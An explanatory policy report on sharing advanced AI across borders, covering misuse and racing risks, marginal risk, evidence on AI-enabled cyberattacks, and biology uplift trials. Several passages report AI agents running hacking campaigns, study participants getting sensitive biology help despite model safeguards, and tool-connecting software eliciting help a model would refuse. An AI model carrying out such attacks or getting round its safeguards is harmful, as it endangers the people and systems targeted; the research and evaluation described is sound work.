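# Sharing advanced AI: the risks of misuse and racing, and how structured access and compute governance could limit them

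## What does sharing advanced AI mean, and how could it do harm?

International AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to spread AI's gains across borders by sharing resources, access to systems or money. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Most other countries use these models on terms they don't set. The United Nations, several governments and some AI companies have called for wider sharing, especially with low- and middle-income countries, meaning those below the World Bank's high-income threshold (in 2023, a national income of about $14,000 per person). Critics worry that a model able to find flaws in software or explain laboratory methods will also help criminals and repressive governments, and that more competition at the frontier will make developers less careful. Two kinds of control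 might limit these dangers. Under structured access, people use a model through a service that the provider controls, without ever holding a copy of it. Compute governance uses control over AI chips and data centres to monitor, steer or limit what AI people build and run.

### Training, weights and compute

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in a large network acts on the next. Developers find these weights through training. The model attempts an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a vast body of text, images or other data. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand. After training, anyone who has the file can run the model, which means entering a request and computing an answer. They can also alter the model with a further, much cheaper round of training, called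 fine-tuning.

Training a model and running it both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Laws and policies usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. By early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also notes that recent gains have come increasingly from using more compute when a model is run. A country with a good model and few chips therefore gets less out of it than it would have a few years ago.

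AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can be used for good or harm. A system that writes working software can also write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers for a doctor might do the same for someone planning an attack. Providers therefore often cannot remove a harmful ability without also removing a useful one.

### Three forms of sharing

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They sort the options by what is shared: the inputs to AI, the finished systems, or the proceeds.

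The inputs, or development resources, are compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could pool compute and ration access to it, as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. They could also pay for developers in poorer countries to rent compute from cloud companies. Talent programmes train engineers and try to keep them at home, which is hard. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Shared data can fill gaps that commercial developers leave. The company Cohere's Aya project, for instance, collected text in dozens of under-represented languages. None of these inputs does much alone, since chips and engineers are of little use without each other.

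People can have different levels of access to an AI system. The most limited is an application, such as a chat window. An application programming interface (API) lets a programmer's own software send requests to a model on the provider's servers, so a local firm could use one to build a crop-advice service. The fullest level is access to the model's weights. When a developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight.

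Money is the most flexible form of sharing, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. So far, there have been more proposals for sharing money than actual payments. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Other proposals would tax AI profits to pay for more foreign aid, or set up a global fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends.

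| What changes hands | What the recipient can do with it | Can the provider see the use? | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train, alter and run any model that the number of chips allows | Not by default; the deal would have to include inspection or reporting | Only future deliveries |
| Cloud compute | The same work, on rented machines | In part: the provider knows the account and the volume, and could classify the type of work | Yes |
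| Skills, data, training know-how | Build and adapt models, given enough compute | No | No, apart from future courses and updates |
| Application or API access | Use the model and build products on it, with limited power to change it | Yes, since requests pass through the provider's servers | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and remove its safeguards | Not by default | No |
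| Money | Buy any of the above, or something else | Only through accounts and audits | Only future payments |

Weights and API access sit at opposite ends of this range. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer who discovers abuse can restrict or block access to a closed model, but can't control existing copies of released weights. Chips are more like weights in this respect, and cloud compute is more like an API. Recipients, however, are more secure when access can't be withdrawn. A clinic whose software depends on a foreign API can lose it overnight, which wouldn't happen if the clinic had its own copy of a model and a machine to run it on. The power to withdraw access is a safety measure, but it also gives the provider leverage over the recipient, which is the basis for the charge that sharing can turn into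 coercion.

### Why share, and who is doing it

The first reason to share advanced AI is to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity and improve health care, schooling and farming in the countries where most of them live, if those countries can get access to it. Dennis and colleagues calculated that at January 2025 prices a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. A second reason is self-determination. Countries that only rent AI have little say in how it treats their languages, laws and customs, and may become dependent on their suppliers. The supplying states also want markets and allies, can offer access in return for a commitment to safety standards, and benefit when a neighbour has better defences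 against hackers or earlier warning of an epidemic. Some also hope that a country with a share in the benefits will see less need to race for them.

Much of what governments now do to share advanced AI looks more like export promotion than aid. The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers complete packages of US technology, including hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Approved packages may receive diplomatic backing, federal finance and faster export licensing. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said in an International Trade Administration statement that the purpose was a global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards,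 and values". In November 2026 the Commerce Department picked the first 33 packages. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". It was also about to accept proposals for single deals that leave out parts of the full package, according to Stan (2026), *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

It is unclear how much of this sharing would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and warn against merely approving deals the industry would pursue regardless. The biggest transfers also do not go to poor countries. In the same month, the United States agreed to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, a high-income country, according to the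 U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). By comparison, the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million in finance for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

China's offer leans more on training, applications and free models. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said that China would enable 30 countries to use Mazu, an AI system for severe-weather warnings. Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to *Xi calls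 for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. This total is a poor measure of how many people use the models, since one user can download many files, but it suggests that downloads are by far the largest channel through which Chinese AI spreads. Buyers can also turn to India and the Gulf states, according to Dhanani's *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026).

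### Two routes to harm

Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing advanced AI could raise risk by giving access to more people who would misuse it and by giving more developers the means to compete at the frontier.

Misuse includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and intrusive surveillance. Wider access increases the number of people who could misuse AI and makes oversight harder, because security rules have to hold across many more organisations and legal systems. The provider's problem depends on who the wrongdoer is. A recipient government might use shared chips or models against its own citizens. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help in that case, because the provider already knows who the customer is and is unsure only of the purpose. If the wrongdoers are people in the recipient country, such as a fraud ring or a lone extremist, the provider has to pick them out from thousands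 of honest users. Outsiders may steal what a provider has shared or obtain it by diversion, the transfer of chips or access from an approved recipient to someone without approval. In these cases, the supplier and the recipient government may be at fault only for poor security.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, even though no chips move. Indonesia and Brazil are also founding members of the Shanghai organisation. The governments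 that most want to attract data centres may thus be dealing with both suppliers at once, and be distrusted by at least one of them.

Sharing advanced AI could do harm even if no one misuses it, because it could encourage racing, in which developers or states give up safety work to get ahead or keep up. With more developers competing, each may feel more pressure to cut testing short to avoid losing customers to a rival that takes more risks. This objection is awkward for advocates of sharing, because many of them want it to create new developers in poorer countries. But the risk depends on what is shared. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a subsidised API account or a modest grant of cloud time will not turn anyone into a frontier developer, though chips worth tens of billions might.

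Dennis and colleagues think the harm from either route could outweigh the benefits, and that poorer countries could suffer most from cross-border attacks because they have fewer means to respond. They also call the likelihood of grave misuse contentious. They show that sharing could be dangerous, but not how dangerous any particular act of sharing is.

### Marginal risk

The useful measure for that question is marginal risk, the risk that an act of sharing adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues developed it for open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and older tools such as web search, but it suits any kind of sharing.

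The marginal risk of sharing a model is the extra harm to expect from giving people access to it, after the provider's safeguards have blocked what they can. Suppose a donor pays for students at a university in Ghana to use a frontier model through an API, and one of them tries to have it write fraudulent emails. If a free model on the student's own laptop writes them just as well, the gift adds almost nothing to the risk of email fraud, however much damage such fraud does in total. But if the frontier model can also find unknown flaws in banking software, and no free model can, the gift could give the student a new way to do harm. A measure of everything bad the model could do would treat the emails and the bank flaws alike, so it wouldn't help the donor decide whether to pay.

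Researchers can study part of marginal risk by experiment. They give some people an AI system and others only the usual tools, set both groups the same harmful task, and compare how well they perform. The improvement with AI is called uplift. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how good the defences are. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on seven kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since, so the risks they inferred to be low in some areas cannot be assumed to be still low.

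The baseline also rises with each open-weight release, because the release adds to what everyone can already do. This lowers the marginal risk of the next release of similar ability. A long series of small increases in risk can still add up to a large one, so the comparison needs an explicit starting point. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a tool would have reached a country through the market within a few months, a programme to share it adds little danger and little benefit.

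## Does wider access make cyberattacks easier?

Cyberattacks are a good first test of marginal risk because researchers can try AI models on practice networks and investigators can examine real break-ins. Many attacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Attackers take advantage of the flaw with code called an exploit. The software's maker can fix the flaw with a patch, but the patch protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. Finding zero-days and writing exploits for them used to require scarce experts, but AI models can now do both.

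### What the models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025 no model could complete any exercise at that level. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

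Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also beat a second network, which no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. The institute also estimated the length of the tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend. It is hard to tell how far ahead, because they solved nearly all of the longest exercises, and only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more.

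These two networks were easy targets. Each attempt started with the attacker already inside, nobody was defending the system, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all their completed runs, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so the result shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning to all organisations, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

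Models have found flaws in real software too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme, begun in April, that lets selected organisations use the company's Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. An early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, that would have let an outsider crash any machine running it. A follow-up in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

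The model overrates some of what it finds. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. If that rate held for all 6,202, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on.

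People who can't get the strongest closed models can soon get something similar. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three newer test networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November.

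Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At list prices, one long attempt to attack a test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### Who has attacked with AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of published cases, listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026, including 177 from 2026 and 80 from 2025. AI has also taken over more of the work. In all 27 cases from 2024 it only assisted a human attacker, but in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 it carried out at least part of the attack itself. The tally leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up, and some of the increase may come from closer attention. Only 57 of the 289 cases are backed by reports from two or more independent publishers.

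*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a hacking campaign that used AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and operate other software. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was looking for exposed copies of a program that coordinates such agents. Through one copy, Fagerland could watch the hacker's agents at work. The hacker gave them fewer than 100 characters of instructions, written in Chinese. From 25 September the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 American, Canadian, Australian and Japanese shopping sites, and they got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker seems to have used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, at a cost of about $5,000, or $50 per break-in.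 It isn't clear how much data the hacker took. Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and another victim, SharkNinja, said that its site held only product support pages.

In November, Google reported a more advanced system that its analysts believe ran the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the operators left comments in Russian in their code and that the data they had collected pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. The operators combined frontier models with models hosted on their own machines, and targeted flaws for which software makers had just published patches. Google did not attribute the attack to any group or government.

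Other criminals have succeeded with ordinary programming tools. In August the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a coding assistant owned by SpaceX, to break into seven organisations. A month later Gambit documented a series of attacks in which AI agents helped breach 25 companies and thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

Hackers working for states also use AI. The tally's entries for February 2024 include five groups that used ChatGPT, all with code names that Microsoft gives to hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. In its November report, Google also described a China-linked group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

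The victims so far are in both rich and poorer countries. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). In the same month, India's national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers with AI tools were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

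### What the attackers were short of

None of these attackers seems to have lacked access to AI. Much of the AI that investigators could identify was on general sale, and some attackers also ran models on their own machines. Others stole access, and the tally includes several cases from 2024 and 2025 in which intruders hijacked someone else's account with a cloud AI service. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, believes nearly all attackers use AI, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Investigators usually know what language an attacker wrote in but not where the attacker lives, so the cases can't show whether any particular country's access made a difference.

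Most of these attackers wanted money or intelligence, and would have wanted it without AI. AI mainly gave them labour. A successful break-in in the Chinese-speaking hacker's campaign typically took the agents about 23 hours. A hundred such break-ins come to some 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person, not counting the 1,100 or so sites where the agents failed. AI may have supplied skill as well. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of what the agents did and said it was beyond a beginner. But nobody knows how good the hacker was, or how many sites the same person would have breached by hand in those weeks. The case is strong evidence that AI lets attackers carry out more attacks with less work, but it doesn't measure the uplift as a controlled experiment would.

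A programme that paid for API accounts in a lower-income country would have changed little of this, provided it offered models already on sale with their usual safeguards. It would lower the price, and $5,000 is a lot of money in a low-income country, but an attacker who can't afford Claude can rent a weaker open-weight model for far less. A donor's account also has a named holder and a record of requests, so it is poorly suited to crime unless someone steals it. The added risk of cyberattack from ordinary API access therefore looks small.

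The added danger could be much larger if the programme gave out something that attackers can't already buy, such as a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards or large amounts of compute. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a fairly well-secured network unaided. In AISI's tests, models got further the more compute they could use, and the best were still improving when they reached the limit. With an open-weight model and enough chips, a criminal group or an intelligence service could attack thousands of targets at once, and no provider would see the requests. A shipment of chips could therefore add more danger than thousands of student accounts.

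Some observers think that even wide access to the strongest models would be bearable. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A leak would have led to more incidents, in Lambert's view, but it would have sped up existing trouble rather than created a new order of harm. As evidence, Lambert pointed to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert judged to have reached the same level. Little had visibly changed for more than a month after its release.

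A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and some people named it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) maintains that the argument largely stands, but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have had to bring victims to a malicious website.

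The figures since then partly support Lambert. Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is steep, but public services haven't collapsed, and AI may not account for all of the increase. After developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. It's still too early to settle the question, because AISI found no open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5 until Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public only since November.

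### Does access help defenders more?

Advocates of sharing reply that a hospital or bank can use the same ability to find its own flaws before an attacker does. If attackers already have capable AI, withholding it mostly hurts people who obey the rules. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case like this. In July 2026, an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company first turned to a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face then fought off the attack with the help of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model.

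There is good evidence that defenders benefit. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank in Project Glasswing used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. AISI ran several frontier models against a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks and found a previously unknown error in its cloud settings that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

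But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and fixing is now the slower step. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The number patched was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that period remained. But a serious flaw also took two weeks to patch on average, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a less capable model that was already on sale.

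This weakens the defensive case for sharing, though less for some recipients than for others. A payments company in Nairobi or a tax authority in Dhaka that writes its own software could use AI to find and fix flaws in it, and be safer within weeks. A district hospital usually runs software that someone else wrote. However good its AI, it can't repair a flaw in its patient-records system and has to wait for the supplier's patch, then install it. Such a hospital would benefit most from software that the supplier still maintains and a staff member whose job is to keep it up to date. A search for software flaws also might not have stopped the payment fraud in India, where attackers misused procedures that the firms trusted.

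Everyone who installs a patch benefits from it, including people in countries with no access to the model that found the flaw. Anthropic makes this point about its first partners, whose products run on billions of devices. In that sense Project Glasswing is already a form of benefit sharing. But it covers only the software its members maintain, which may not include a land registry or mobile-money system used in only one country.

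Patches also endanger those who are slow to install them, because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. The Russian-speaking group in Google's report had automated its attacks on newly patched software. Organisations with few or no security staff will tend to install patches last, and so stand to lose the most as attackers get faster. If more capable defenders find and patch thousands of flaws, a ministry that never updates its servers could be worse off than before.

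Access for defenders has spread slowly compared with the need. The 11 partners that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing were all American. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which it didn't list, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month a US export order suspended access to the newer Mythos 5. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

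Timing matters because the defenders' advantage is temporary. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, a bank or government with early access has roughly that long to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers can download a similar model. An organisation in a lower-income country that spends half a year negotiating for access gets the tool at about the same time as attackers, and still has all the patching to do.

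## Does wider access make biological weapons easier to build?

Biological weapons use pathogens or toxins to cause harm, so researchers can't ethically test whether an AI model helps people build them the way they can test its hacking ability on a practice network. The evidence instead comes from written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials with harmless organisms. Though indirect, this evidence is important because a virus that spread between people could kill millions.

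### Four obstacles

An attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and the intent to kill. Much of the knowledge is in published papers, but it is scattered and written for specialists. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can gather it, explain it and answer follow-up questions, so AI could help an attacker most with knowledge.

Skill is harder to pass on in words. Biologists call much of it tacit knowledge, such as a sense of how healthy cells look or when an experiment is failing. A model can coach someone through some of this, but the person still has to practise. The model also can't supply equipment or samples, and the companies that sell them can still check their customers. Intent depends least on AI. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and most of them have no biological training.

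Help with one obstacle to building a biological weapon matters most to someone who has already overcome the others. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and members with scientific training in the early 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who had the skill and the materials.

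### Tests on paper

In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic. The students got some relevant information, but the exercise had no comparison group without chatbots, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped.

Two studies in 2024 tested whether language models help people more than the internet alone. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, had 36 experts, students and novices plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The quality of the plans hardly differed. OpenAI gave similar tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results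 are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 gave a very different impression. Its questions are about practical laboratory work that has gone wrong, and a model or person has to pick out every correct statement from a list. Experts averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But the test measures what a model knows, not whether a novice could use its answers.

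In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

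Developers also run their own trials. In early 2025, Anthropic found that novices wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Claude than without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only eight to ten people. Later trials tested trained biologists. People with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial, participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's published results.

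### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

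Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and other results hint at one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of the 22 tracked intermediate steps except one. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

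A much smaller trial in 2025 also found no clear effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices attempt a harmless task with bacteria, some with AI and some without, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

### Why the answers differ

A written test supplies a clear question and all the facts needed to answer it. In a laboratory, people have to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built from figures in scientific papers may also miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were drawn from what the scientists had decided.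 One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it.

A lack of hands-on skill may explain less of the Active Site result than it first seemed to. In one task, participants had to choose the right components and method before starting at the bench, which they could do entirely on paper. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Only 12 completed the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues re-examined the notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that just 29 had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

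Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect that a new trial could show greater uplift. That is plausible, but the 29 may have been the more able participants, and if so, other novices would have done worse at the bench even with good advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. It draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among the three and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Yet 144 of the 153 people in the Active Site trial didn't complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide. Inexperience is still an obstacle, but it's unwise to assume it will remain one.

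People with some training are a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it guessed figures and made errors of scale, which users with relevant knowledge caught and others carried forward. The laboratory trials recruited novices, so they can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks only one speciality.

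Even a precise measure of uplift wouldn't give the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift. This is a judgment about an event with very few precedents, but it reflects the fact that most people who gain the ability will never intend an attack.

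### How developers classify their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new one. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2 because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only experts catch. The biology experts who tested it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

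Such classifications are partly precautionary. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The uncertainty now concerns the higher threshold, CB-2. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision on that threshold much less clear than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

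OpenAI's High threshold roughly covers help for novices with known threats, and its Critical threshold covers help for experts with new ones. The company first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sets out separate tests for the two levels.

These judgments determine who gets which model. Anthropic's public Fable models have safety classifiers that block many requests about dual-use biology. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI also limits its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, to trusted users. The blocks hinder honest scientists too. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable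 5 blocked by about 85% in August 2026 because the blocks were stopping too much harmless work, but it continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models that work with proteins and genes instead of ordinary language. They predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins and genetic sequences. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could also use them to look for a more harmful toxin or virus. Many can be downloaded for free and run on modest hardware, so limits on chatbots or large shipments of chips do little to keep people from getting them. A few developers have, however, left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

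Until recently, few people could use biological design tools well. Language models are changing this because they can now plan a project, operate specialised tools and interpret the output. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the software connecting a model to such tools can make the model more capable, and can even produce help that the model would refuse to give directly. Someone still has to make and test whatever the computer proposes. Sharing the design tools adds little risk because anyone can already get them, but sharing a language model that lets non-specialists use them could add more.

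### Whose access is dangerous?

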